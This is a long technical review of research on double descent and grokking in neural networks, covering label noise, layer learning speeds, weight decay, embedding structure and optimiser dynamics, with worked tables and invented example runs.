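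Networks often fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters, and the number depended on the data, the labels, the architecture and the training method. Among the image datasets, networks could fit the most examples from MNIST and the fewest from ImageNet. They fitted many more correct labels than random ones, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters. Networks also fitted more data when each update used a mini-batch rather than the full training set. These results support the decision to abandon parameter counts, but they also mean that nobody can predict the position of the peak from a network's design alone.

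The criterion is even less informative within a single training run. If larger training sets are harder to fit, effective model complexity reaches n just when the average training error on n examples falls to ε. Saying that test error peaks near this point therefore only means that it peaks when the network has nearly fitted its data. Nakkiran and colleagues did find that the ridge of high test error followed the boundary of zero training error across widths and epochs, but this regularity does not explain why test error rises.

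The hypothesis also allows any outcome in the critical regime, so only a rise in test error far from the threshold could refute it. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) report such a rise in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*. When label noise was high enough relative to the size of the training set, test loss rose again in very wide networks, sometimes with only 20% of the labels wrong. They call this the final ascent, and saw it in several kinds of image network, including one trained on car photographs with naturally occurring label errors.

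Their explanation comes from a linear network with random first-layer weights. The variance caused by label noise keeps growing with width, in proportion to the noise divided by the number of examples. When it is large enough, it outweighs the benefits of width. Stronger regularisation made the final ascent more pronounced, because it helped networks of intermediate width most. The hypothesis can accommodate this result if these networks are counted as still not "sufficiently" past the threshold, but the claim that larger networks do better beyond the critical regime has little content if that regime can stretch to arbitrarily wide networks.

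### Small, medium and large networks over one run

Longer training raises effective model complexity, so Nakkiran and colleagues expected test error to peak over training time as well. They called this pattern epoch-wise double descent and described three cases with ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise.

A small network never comes close to fitting its training set. Its test error falls throughout training, so there is no reason to stop early.

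A medium-sized network barely fits the training set by the end of training. Its test error falls while it learns patterns that hold for most images, then rises as it fits the wrong labels. The run ends near the threshold, where test error is high, so the error curve is U-shaped and stopping training at its lowest point helps.

A large network starts the same way but reaches the threshold well before training ends. Test error peaks there and then falls again. In some runs with 10% label noise, test error ended below its first minimum. The pattern appeared with three optimisers and three learning-rate schedules. Gamba and colleagues reproduced the pattern with simpler networks and no regularisation. Their networks reached the interpolation threshold at a width of 15, and only wider ones showed a second descent within 4,000 epochs.

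Epoch-wise double descent seems to depend more on label noise than model-wise double descent does. On CIFAR-100 without added label noise, Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error peaked as networks grew wider but not during training. The same was true of their translation models. The larger networks each crossed the interpolation threshold during training, so crossing it is not enough to make test error rise.

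Stephenson and Lee measured how much label noise double descent requires. They trained ResNet18s of several widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 10% of the labels wrong, and repeated every combination ten times. With clean labels, test error fell steadily at every width, and they saw no double descent at any noise level below 2.5%. At 2.5%, a small bump appeared in the test error of the wider networks, about as large as the random fluctuations in the curve. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also reports that removing the label noise eliminated the second rise and fall.

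### Parts that learn at different speeds

Heckel and Yilmaz (2021), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, offer an explanation that does not involve the interpolation threshold. They start with linear regression in which some features vary much more than others. Gradient descent learns the coefficients of strongly varying features quickly and those of weakly varying features slowly. When there are many more examples than features, each feature adds roughly this much to the error:

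signal × u² + noise × (1 − u)²

Here u is the share of the coefficient that training has not yet learned. It starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step. The first term is the error from signal the model is still missing, and the second is the error from noise it has fitted. Their sum traces a U-shaped curve for each feature, and the total error is the sum of these curves.

In an invented example with two features, the fast one has a signal of 2 and its u shrinks by 10% per step. The slow one has a signal of 3 and its u shrinks by 0.1% per step. Both have a noise term of 2.

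| Step | Error from fast feature | Error from slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 2.96 | 3.96 |
| 40 | 1.94 | 2.77 | 4.71 |
| 900 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 3.20 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

By step 7 the model has learned about half of the fast coefficient. It then fits the noise in that feature, and the total error rises. Meanwhile it slowly learns the other coefficient, which lowers the total error again until the model fits the noise in that feature too. The error falls twice even though the model has far fewer features than examples and never comes close to fitting its training data perfectly.

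The example also suggests a remedy, raising the learning rate for the slow feature so that both coefficients converge at the fast rate. The two U-shaped curves then reach their lowest points at nearly the same time, and the total has one minimum, 2.22 at step 8, well below anything in the table.

Heckel and Yilmaz applied the same idea to a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet18, both trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. At the start of training, the five-layer network's outputs responded most strongly to changes in the final layer, so that layer learned faster than the ones before it. Lowering its learning rate removed the second rise and gave a lower minimum test error. In the ResNet18, the later layers learned faster, and cutting their learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 after a few epochs also removed the second rise.

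They also measured bias and variance in the five-layer network. As networks grow in size, bias usually falls, while variance rises to a peak and then falls. As training went on, however, variance kept rising, while bias fell, rose and fell again. This is evidence against the idea that training longer acts like using a larger model. The learning-rate experiments are less conclusive about the cause, because a layer that learns a thousand times more slowly probably also takes longer to memorise wrong labels, and that alone could flatten the peak.

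Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, reached a similar conclusion using another linear model, which overfits the features it learns quickly while it is starting to fit the slow ones. Stephenson and Lee's model adds the condition that label noise affects only the fast features. The slow features are informative and nearly free of noise, so learning them late in training improves predictions.

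Stephenson and Lee tested this in a real network by removing detail from the training images. Principal components are the directions in which a collection of images varies, ordered by how much it varies along each. Coarse patterns of light and colour come first and fine detail comes last. When they kept only the 100 largest components out of 3,072, which hold 90% of the variation, a ResNet18 could still fit the noisy training set, but epoch-wise double descent disappeared. Test error was higher overall, as expected if the missing detail was useful. The increase may also be partly because they left the test images intact, so the networks were tested on a kind of image they had not trained on.

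Their other intervention did not change the data. After each stretch of ordinary training, they kept the earlier layers and used a formula to set the final layer's weights to approximately the values they would reach if that layer were trained forever on the earlier layers' features. The second rise disappeared at every noise level from 0% to 40%. On noisy data, test error was also lower than with ordinary training.

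Stephenson and Lee present this as a counterexample to the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues, since test error doesn't peak when the procedure passes the threshold. Taken literally, the hypothesis is only that test error might rise there, so the result doesn't contradict it. But the result does show that the rise depends on how the network reaches the threshold, which effective model complexity doesn't measure.

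The two remedies rest on conflicting accounts of which part of the network learns more slowly. Heckel and Yilmaz slow the final layer because, by their measurements, it learns too fast. Stephenson and Lee train it to completion because they expect it to keep changing after the earlier layers have settled. Both remedies removed the second rise in a ResNet18. There is therefore good evidence that a mismatch in timing between parts of the network contributes to epoch-wise double descent, but much weaker evidence about which part lags behind.

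### How clean and mislabelled images separate

None of these accounts explains how a network can memorise thousands of wrong labels and still predict well. Kubo, Uda and Iida studied this in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026), using fully connected networks of three, five and seven layers, where every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise and tracked the correctly labelled and mislabelled images separately.

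The seven-layer network went through three phases. Until about epoch 100, it learned only the correct labels. From then until about epoch 7,000, it also learned the wrong ones, and test loss rose. After that, with both sets of labels well fitted, test loss fell until training ended at epoch 100,000. The five-layer and three-layer networks trained for a million epochs and ended up fitting both sets about as well, but had no second descent. Test loss levelled off in the five-layer network and rose in the three-layer network.

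This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis in its simple form. Nakkiran and colleagues say that small networks miss the second descent because they never get past the threshold, but here all three networks fitted their data closely and only the largest showed a second descent.

Kubo and colleagues then compared each network's internal activity on correctly labelled and mislabelled images. For each class, they averaged the activity in every hidden layer separately over the correctly labelled images, such as frogs labelled "frog", and the mislabelled ones. They measured the angle between the two averages with cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The similarity fell during training, most in the layers near the output. In the seven-layer and five-layer networks, the fall began around epoch 1,000, when the loss on wrong labels started to drop steeply. In the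 three-layer network, it began around epoch 30,000 and was smaller.

Test images showed a related pattern in the two larger networks. Correctly classified images produced activity like that of correctly labelled training images, and misclassified images produced activity like that of mislabelled ones. Some of this pattern is inevitable, because activity just before the output has to differ if the answers differ.

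Kubo and colleagues propose that a small part of the network learns to handle the general patterns, which leaves the rest free to memorise exceptions. They link this to a single unit in the second hidden layer of the seven-layer network. At about the time of the second descent, its activity began to far exceed that of its neighbours, and it varied with the true class of the image, not the label. But they did not switch the unit off to see whether the second descent would vanish, and similar units also appeared late in the two smaller networks, which never recovered. Separation can't be the whole explanation either, because the five-layer network separated the two groups about as well as the seven-layer one.

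*Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports a comparable effect of model size. As networks grew wider, mislabelled images became more isolated among correctly labelled images of their true class in the learned feature space, which makes a new image more likely to have correctly labelled neighbours. This seems to conflict with the finding of Gamba and colleagues that wide networks spread a wrong label over a range of altered images. Both findings can be true if those ranges are small compared with the distance to a typical test image, but neither study made that comparison.

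### When to stop training

If a model is trained for the full run and the checkpoint with the lowest validation error is then chosen, this finds the second minimum if it is lower. To save time, researchers often stop training once the error has not improved for a set number of epochs, and only this form of early stopping can miss the second descent.

Whether stopping at the first minimum of test error gives a worse network depends on the label noise. In Stephenson and Lee's runs, a ResNet18 of standard width with 2.5% to 5% of the labels wrong reached its lowest test error at the end of training. At 10% noise, the error still fell a second time but never below the first minimum, so stopping early was better. With a wider network, the second descent still gave the lowest error at 7.5% noise.

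These percentages belong to one training recipe. Nakkiran and colleagues had runs at 10% noise in which the second minimum was the lower one.

Stopping each run at its best point usually removes the peak over model size as well, since few of the networks have reached the threshold by then. Nakkiran and colleagues found an exception in ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise, where the peak remained. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2021) reports that weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, can also reduce double descent in neural networks when it is well tuned. With a fixed, modest amount of weight decay, five-layer networks on noisy CIFAR-10 still showed double descent.

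A second descent can take a long time to appear. In the seven-layer network of Kubo and colleagues, it began only after about 7,000 epochs, and their two smaller networks showed no second descent in a million epochs.

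## Grokking: the original experiments and the conditions they need

The longest delays before test performance improved in the double descent experiments came from training on photographs, thousands of which were mislabelled. Power and colleagues found similarly long delays when training on arithmetic tables with no wrong labels.

### Filling in a table

Each task is an operation table. A row symbol and a column symbol pick out a cell, and the cell contains the answer. The researchers put a random selection of cells in the training set and test the network on the others. This small example hides 10 of its 25 cells:

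| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | c | ? | d | ? | b |
| **b** | a | b | ? | d | ? |
| **c** | ? | c | ? | b | a |
| **d** | e | ? | b | a | ? |
| **e** | ? | e | a | ? | d |

The rule is addition modulo 5, so a total of 5 becomes 0 and 6 becomes 1. The letter b stands for 0, d for 1, a for 2, e for 3 and c for 4. The hidden cell in row e, column a is 3 + 2, which becomes 0, so the answer is b. The network isn't given this key. It receives each symbol as an arbitrary token and can learn how the symbols are related only from the visible cells.

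Most of Power and colleagues' tables used arithmetic modulo 97. Another used the 120 ways of reordering five objects, and each entry was the combined effect of two reorderings. They trained a transformer (the type of network used in language models) with two layers and about 400,000 parameters.

The best-known of the original grokking experiments trained a network on division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Excluding division by zero, there are 9,312 equations. Half of them went into the training set, so the network had about 86 parameters per training equation. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy stayed near chance, about 1%, until roughly step 100,000, and came close to perfect only towards step 1,000,000.

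The most famous grokking curve comes from a deliberately extreme run. Power and colleagues turned off weight decay, which features in most explanations of grokking, and trained for a million steps instead of their usual 100,000 to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They saw delayed generalisation with many operations, but mainly when the training set was close to the smallest that still allowed the network to generalise. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose nearly together.

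The validation loss in the division run showed a double descent. It fell at first, then rose while validation accuracy stayed flat, and began to fall again only at about the time accuracy started to improve. The first minimum came before the network had fitted its training data, so stopping training there would have ended the run almost immediately.

### Less data, longer waits

Shrinking the training set mainly increased the time these tables took to learn to high validation accuracy, as long as the set did not become too small, whereas in most supervised learning it lowers the final accuracy. Power and colleagues measured the median time over seven runs on the table of reorderings. With 25% to 30% of the table in the training set, each percentage point less raised the time to reach 99% validation accuracy by 40% to 50%, which compounds to a five- to eightfold increase over five points.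 The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

On the same table, they compared training methods by how much data the network needed to generalise within 100,000 steps. With weight decay, it needed less than half as much as with most of the other methods. Shrinking the weights towards their starting values instead of zero also helped, but less. They infer that a preference for small weights explains only part of weight decay's benefit. Random noise in the updates helped too. The network generalised only when the learning rate was within a tenfold range.

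If a run has not generalised by the end of a fixed training budget, we cannot tell whether it never will or only needs more steps. The division run, for example, would have counted as a failure if training had stopped at 100,000 steps.

### Tables that networks fail to complete

Networks trained on one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table in the training set. They memorised the training cells and got the rest wrong.

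Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, proposed a rule for which polynomials a network can learn. It should succeed if the answer comes from transforming x and y separately, adding the results, and transforming the sum. Multiplication qualifies because powers turn it into addition. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3, so multiplying 4 by 3 amounts to adding the exponents 2 and 3. Doshi and colleagues then trained two-layer networks on half of each table, using pairs of polynomials that differ by one term:

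| Polynomial modulo 97 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (2x + 3y)⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ − x² | 100% | 3.9% |
| (4x + y²)³ | 100% | 100% |
| (4x + y²)³ + xy | 100% | 2.3% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² | 100% | 100% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² − y | 100% | 72.3% |

The last row does not fit a clean division into learnable and unlearnable operations, although the same polynomial modulo 23 gave only 2.6%. The rule is also not necessary for every network. Power and colleagues' transformers generalised on an operation that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even, which cannot be written in the required form. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) proves the negative half of the classification, but only for one exactly solvable type of network.

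Doshi and colleagues set the weights of deeper networks by hand, combining parts that multiply with a part that adds. These networks correctly filled in every cell of the tables for several polynomials that networks trained in the ordinary way could not learn. The hand-set networks had 3,500 hidden units and the trained ones had 5,000, so having too few units does not explain the failures.

A complicated formula doesn't prevent grokking either. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, took the table for addition modulo 97 and shuffled its rows, columns and answer symbols. Written as polynomials, the shuffled tables have about 9,100 terms. In all 30 training runs on them, the network memorised the visible cells and later generalised, with a median accuracy of 100% on the hidden ones. For comparison, they also trained networks on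 random Latin squares, which are tables where each symbol appears once in every row and column. The polynomials for these look just as complicated. In all 24 runs, the network fitted the training cells but ended with an accuracy below 0.14% on the rest, well under the 1% expected from guessing. A network can do worse than guessing here by repeating a symbol from the same row or column, which is always wrong.

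Gu and colleagues also proved that, for large enough tables, no method that relies on the visible cells alone can complete a typical random Latin square to any fixed accuracy. Networks fail on such squares because the visible cells do not determine the rest. This does not explain their failure on x³ + xy² + y, which has a short rule that they do not learn in training.

### Replication with other networks

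Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, varied depth, architecture, activation function and weight decay on addition modulo 97, with 20% of the table in the training set. Weight decay had the largest effect. These are their results for a four-layer fully connected network, with the delay counted from 99% training accuracy to 99% test accuracy:

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average delay (steps) |
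|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within 400,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | training data never fitted |

With too little weight decay, the networks memorised the training data but did not go on to generalise, while with too much they could not even memorise it, which some authors call confusion. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts the same three ranges of weight decay. In the division run of Power and colleagues, a network with no weight decay still generalised when given half the table and a million steps, so the lower limit probably depends on the budget.

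The other effects are hard to separate from weight decay. Four-layer networks at first generalised in none of five runs, while two-layer networks generalised in four of five. An eight-layer version generalised in three of five, but it was also wider and had extra components that stabilise training. Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need such stabilisation. But four-layer networks without those components generalised in all five runs once they were wider and had a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay, so depth alone did not cause the earlier failures.

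The activation function, which each unit applies to its summed inputs, shows the same dependence. In the wider four-layer networks, the average delay was 45,600 steps with GELU, a smoothed version of max(x, 0), and 196,800 with max(x, 0) itself. Under the stronger decay, networks with GELU never generalised, while those with max(x, 0) did in two of five runs.

When weight decay was tuned separately for each architecture, transformers took 1.9 times as long as fully connected networks, though the two also used different optimizers. That ratio is uncertain because there were few runs. At the transformer's best weight decay setting, the average delay was 24,000 steps over three runs but 50,800 over five.

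### How often it fails

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) measured success rates over many runs of a transformer with 11,856 parameters. The main task was addition modulo 10, which has 100 possible input pairs. At a weight decay of 0.01, about a quarter of 300 runs succeeded. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 20% with no weight decay, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.

Each run had a seed, a number that fixes its random choices. Ootani repeated all 300 runs with the same seeds but let the computer add numbers in a different order, which changes only the rounding errors. The number of successes rose only from 74 to 81, but 49 seeds switched between success and failure. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds. In earlier, smaller samples, graphics processors had seemed to suppress grokking, but the effect disappeared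 in the larger paired comparison.

These figures measure how often the network generalised and give little information about how long generalisation was delayed. A run counted as a success if its best accuracy on held-out cells reached 70%. Training accuracy was only briefly ahead of held-out accuracy. The network had also had some prior training on web text.

In *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026), Ootani trained transformers from scratch with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters. To succeed, a run now had to reach 70% in two consecutive tests. Ootani treated runs that had not succeeded by 15,000 epochs as unfinished, so for those runs we know only that generalisation would have taken longer. At a weight decay of 0.01, the three sizes succeeded in 10, 8 and 1 of 12 runs, respectively, and at 0.1 and 0.3 every run succeeded. Ootani concludes that the earlier collapse under strong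 decay came from the previous set-up. The new runs do not settle this, because they tested weight decay only up to 0.3 and the published collapse was at 1.

Larger networks also failed more often when a symbol's meaning depended on its position. Ootani gave five of the ten digits a different symbol depending on whether they came first or second in the sum. The smallest network succeeded in 7 of 12 runs, the middle one in 2 and the largest in none. With lower learning rates or three times as much training, the largest network succeeded in at most 1 of 12 runs. Gu and colleagues shuffled rows and columns independently and saw no such failures, probably because their network learns separate features for the two positions, while Ootani's transformers use one set for both.

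Some failures were unavoidable. When Ootani withheld an entire row of the addition table, the training set contained no information about how that row's symbol behaves. The best achievable accuracy, computed exactly, was 71%, and only two or three of the 12 runs at each size reached 70%.

### Grokking without a neural network

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced delayed generalization in linear regression, but they had to arrange the setup carefully. The model had two training points and four inputs: a number, its square, its cube and a rapidly oscillating sine. They started the weight on the useful input at 0.0005 and the other three at 0.9. Validation accuracy lagged from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and caught up around epoch 2,000, though not always to 100%. Grokking on images also involves unusual starting weights. Experimenters obtain it by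 greatly enlarging the initial weights, according to Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*.

Miller and colleagues also saw delayed generalisation in Gaussian processes, even with typical starting values. These models predict by comparing a new input with the training examples, and training adjusts how quickly similarity fades with distance. Delayed generalisation disappeared in both the linear model and the Gaussian process classifiers when they removed the penalty on complexity. They also lengthened the delay in a small neural network by adding random bits to each input, which gave the network more irrelevant detail to fit.

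Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking can occur in ridge regression trained by gradient descent from random weights. Training error falls quickly while test error stays high, but test error eventually becomes arbitrarily small. Reducing the weight decay can make the delay before test error falls arbitrarily long.

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used neither a neural network nor gradient descent. Their method fits the training data exactly, finds which combinations of inputs most affect the predictions, gives those more weight, and fits again. On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. Training loss was zero in every round and only the features changed, so a better fit to the training data cannot have caused the rise.

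### What counts as grokking

To count as grokking, a run must at least fit its training data while it still does badly on held-out data, and later do well on both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the large delay defines grokking, and that high final accuracy is not enough. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that the definition "is not strict". They say researchers are more willing to use the word when the delay is longer, training performance is near-perfect and held-out performance rises more abruptly.

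The thresholds differ widely. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) looks for the smallest network that shows a delay in all ten of its runs, but accepts a delay of any length. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower accuracy threshold because its grammar test has only two possible answers per question.

| Source | Training data fitted | Generalisation reached |
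|---|---|---|
| Manir and Rupa | 99% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 99% accuracy | 98% accuracy |
| Muckatira and colleagues | 80% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
| Ootani, pretrained network | no threshold | best accuracy of at least 70% |
| Ootani, trained from scratch | no threshold | at least 70% in two tests in a row |
| Xu and colleagues, ridge regression | loss below a chosen value | loss below a chosen value |

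Miller and colleagues also accept gradual rises and final accuracies below 100%. Such criteria can determine whether a network counts as having grokked. Manir and Rupa's baseline network levelled off at about 99.35% test accuracy, so with a threshold of 99.5% it would have been recorded as failing to grok, rather than as grokking after a delay of 32,000 steps.

Manir and Rupa describe that network's early test accuracy of 19.9% as near chance, but chance among 97 answers is about 1%. The network adds the features of its two inputs together, so it can't distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. With a fifth of the table in the training set, about a fifth of the held-out sums also appear there in reverse order, and the network can answer these correctly by memorisation alone.

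## Confusion, memorisation, comprehension: how the stages are defined

Papers on grokking use the words confusion, memorisation and comprehension in two ways. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, use them to classify whole training runs, with grokking as a fourth class. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, use them for successive stages of a single run. Neel Nanda and colleagues instead divide a run by the state of the circuits inside the network.

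### Classes of run and stages of a run

Liu and colleagues classify a run by when its accuracy passes 90%:

| Class | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Steps between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | fewer than 1,000 |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | not applicable |
| Confusion | no | no | not applicable |

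Notsawo and colleagues mark four times in a run:

- t₁: training accuracy first exceeds 0%
- t₂: training accuracy first reaches 100%
- t₃: validation accuracy first exceeds 0%
- t₄: validation accuracy first reaches 100%

Confusion lasts until t₁, memorisation from t₁ to t₃, and comprehension from t₃ onwards. The term "grokking" normally refers to runs with a long gap between t₂ and t₄, but these definitions set no minimum gap and, for simplicity, the term covers every run that generalises.

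The table below applies both schemes to four invented runs, each stopped at step 100,000. The accuracy columns give the steps at which accuracy leaves 0%, passes 90% and reaches 100%.

| Run | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Class of the run | Stages within the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50; 600; 800 | 400; 1,300; 1,500 | comprehension | confusion to step 50, memorisation to step 400, then comprehension |
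| B | 50; 600; 800 | 20,000; 60,000; 70,000 | grokking | confusion to step 50, memorisation to step 20,000, then comprehension |
| C | 50; 600; 800 | stays at 0% | memorisation | confusion to step 50, then memorisation |
| D | 50; levels off at 60% | stays at 0% | confusion | confusion to step 50, then memorisation |

Runs A and B go through the same stages but belong to different classes. Run D belongs to the confusion class, although it left the confusion stage at step 50.

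Taken literally, the "above 0%" threshold puts t₁ and t₃ far too early, because a network can get some answers right by guessing. On addition modulo 97, about one guess in 97 is right. If a + b and b + a count as one sum, the table has 4,753 sums. With half of them held out, guessing gets about 24 right, so comprehension would begin before the network had learned anything. "Above 0%" therefore has to mean "clearly above chance", but the definition does not specify how far above. The 100% needed for t₂ and t₄ is too strict, since a network that levels off at 99.9% never reaches it.

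### Parallelograms among the embeddings

To explain why a network generalises at all on these tables, Liu and colleagues built a toy model simple enough to analyse. It learns ordinary addition, without a modulus. The model represents each symbol by a list of numbers called an embedding. To answer i + j, it adds the two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, a small fully connected network that produces the answer. Training adjusts both the embeddings and the decoder. Before training, the embedding of 7 is as likely to lie next to that of 2 as between those of 6 and 8.

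Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9, and each embedding is a single number. If the embeddings of 5, 6, 8 and 9 are 2.5, 3.0, 4.0 and 4.5, both pairs add up to 7.0. The decoder receives the same input for both, so once it has learned to answer 14 for 6 + 8, it also answers 14 for 5 + 9. If the embedding of 9 is 5.1 instead, the second pair adds up to 7.6, and the decoder may give any answer. In two or more dimensions, four embeddings whose pairs have equal sums are the corners of a parallelogram.

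The representation quality index is the share of possible parallelograms that the embeddings actually form:

RQI = parallelograms present / parallelograms possible

With the four symbols 0 to 3, three equalities are possible: 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. Embeddings at 0, 1, 2 and 3 satisfy all of them, so the index is 1. If the last embedding moves to 5, only the first equality holds and the index falls to 1/3. The index is always 1 for evenly spaced points on a line and almost always 0 for random points.

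Liu and colleagues used the parallelograms to predict accuracy, counting a held-out sum as answerable if it formed a parallelogram with a training sum. For one-dimensional embeddings, the prediction agreed well with the accuracy of trained networks. For a table of reorderings of three objects, it gave only a lower bound on accuracy, so those networks must also have generalised in some other way.

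The index also becomes too strict when embeddings have many dimensions, because a decoder can use one orderly dimension and ignore the rest. Modular addition causes a related problem because its embeddings tend to form a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, the embeddings of 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points in the same direction as the sum for 2 and 2 but is shorter. The decoder can answer correctly from the direction alone, without an exact parallelogram.

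### Why ten symbols need about 40% of the sums

The theory assumes an ideal network, which fits its training data perfectly and whose decoder always gives different answers for different inputs. If 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both in the training set, the network can answer 14 to both only if their embedding sums are equal. Each total that occurs k times in the training set therefore imposes k − 1 equations on the embeddings.

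Ten symbols have ten unknown positions. Shifting or stretching the whole arrangement preserves every parallelogram, so two of the ten always remain free, and the training set must supply eight independent equations to force the embeddings onto an evenly spaced line. There are 55 different sums. Averaging over random training sets gives:

| Training sums | Share of all 55 | Average number of equations |
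|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29% | 4.7 |
| 22 | 40% | 8.3 |
| 27 | 49% | 11.9 |

Some equations may be redundant, so eight is a minimum. Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability of a random training set determining the line rises steeply around 40%. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to reach an index of 0.95 also changed sharply there.

The theory also gives a reason why networks take longer to generalise from less data. The direction that the equations constrain most weakly sets the speed at which the embeddings settle. This speed is usually zero below the critical fraction and, on average, rises with more data above it. The predicted times followed the same trend as the measured ones but did not match them closely.

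The 40% figure is for ten symbols. With 97 symbols, by the same count, only about 5% of the sums provide enough equations. A real network may need far more, because nothing prevents its decoder from learning the answer 14 separately for two different inputs. Even a perfect line does not guarantee perfect accuracy, because only one pair of the ten symbols adds up to each of 0, 1, 17 and 18. A network that never trained on one of these sums has no parallelogram to infer the answer from.

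### A race between embeddings and decoder

According to Liu and colleagues, whether a network forms the parallelograms or memorises separate answers depends on whether the embeddings or the decoder learns faster. They trained the toy model with many combinations of learning rates for the two parts. With a fast decoder and slow embeddings, the network memorised, because the decoder could fit the training sums before the embeddings had moved into place. With fast embeddings and an extremely slow decoder, the network generalised late, because the decoder took so long to learn the answers. Comprehension required the embeddings to learn somewhat faster than the decoder.

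They then fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, which produced the map the paper is best known for. Decoders with a high learning rate memorised when weight decay was weak, but ended in confusion when it was strong, because they were too restricted to fit even the training set. Grokking occurred in a strip between comprehension and memorisation, and Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that grokking comes from badly tuned settings.

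Their transformer, trained on addition modulo 53, partly fits this picture. Weight decay on the decoder made it generalise much sooner. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, removed the delay and brought the time to generalise below 1,000 steps. But weight decay had not helped in the toy model. They suspect that weight decay matters more in the transformer because its 256-dimensional embeddings leave far more room for complicated solutions.

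They also produced grokking on MNIST by training on only 1,000 digits and enlarging the starting weights. The map for this network, which treated the last layer as the decoder, had the same four regions. An ordinary image network has no clear boundary between embeddings and decoder, so this is weaker evidence for a race between them.

### Early oscillations and slingshots

Drawing such a map takes a lot of computation when each run lasts tens of thousands of steps. Notsawo and colleagues looked for a sign in the first few hundred steps that a run would later generalise. They trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic tables with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They removed the slow trend from the training loss over the first 400 steps and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations. This energy varied with learning rate and weight decay in a pattern similar to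 that of validation accuracy at step 10,000. In one of their runs, training accuracy was nearly perfect before step 300 and validation accuracy caught up at about step 7,000, so a reliable early sign would save most of the training.

The resemblance between the two maps is not a tested forecast, because Notsawo and colleagues give no cut-off for the energy and no error rate on new runs. Learning rate and weight decay could also affect the oscillations and the final accuracy separately, which would make the maps look alike even if the oscillations had no other connection with generalisation. A harder test would be to predict which of several runs with identical settings will generalise. Because Notsawo and colleagues call every generalising run grokking, their method can at best predict whether a run will generalise by step 10,000, not whether generalisation will be delayed.

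They connect the oscillations with a pattern that Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Slingshot Mechanism*. After a network has fitted its training data, the weights of its last layer grow rapidly while its internal features barely change. The training loss then spikes, and the network briefly gets some training examples wrong. At that point the features change quickly and the last layer's weights stop growing. The cycle can repeat many times. Thilak and colleagues suggest that the weights grow until they reach a region where the loss curves so steeply that the next updates push them out of it.

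They saw slingshots with Adam and similar optimisers but not with plain gradient descent. Adam divides the slope for each weight by an estimate of its recent size, so that weights with small slopes keep moving. In simplified form:

change in weight = learning rate × slope / (size of slope + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Networks trained on division modulo a prime without weight decay went through slingshots and grokked when ε was small. At the largest value, 0.00001, the network had no slingshots and had not generalised after 500,000 updates.

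This is weaker evidence that slingshots cause grokking than it looks, because a larger ε also slows late training. When the slope has a size of 10⁻⁷, the step is 91% of the learning rate with the default ε of 10⁻⁸, but only 1% with an ε of 10⁻⁵. The network may have failed to generalise because its weights almost stopped changing.

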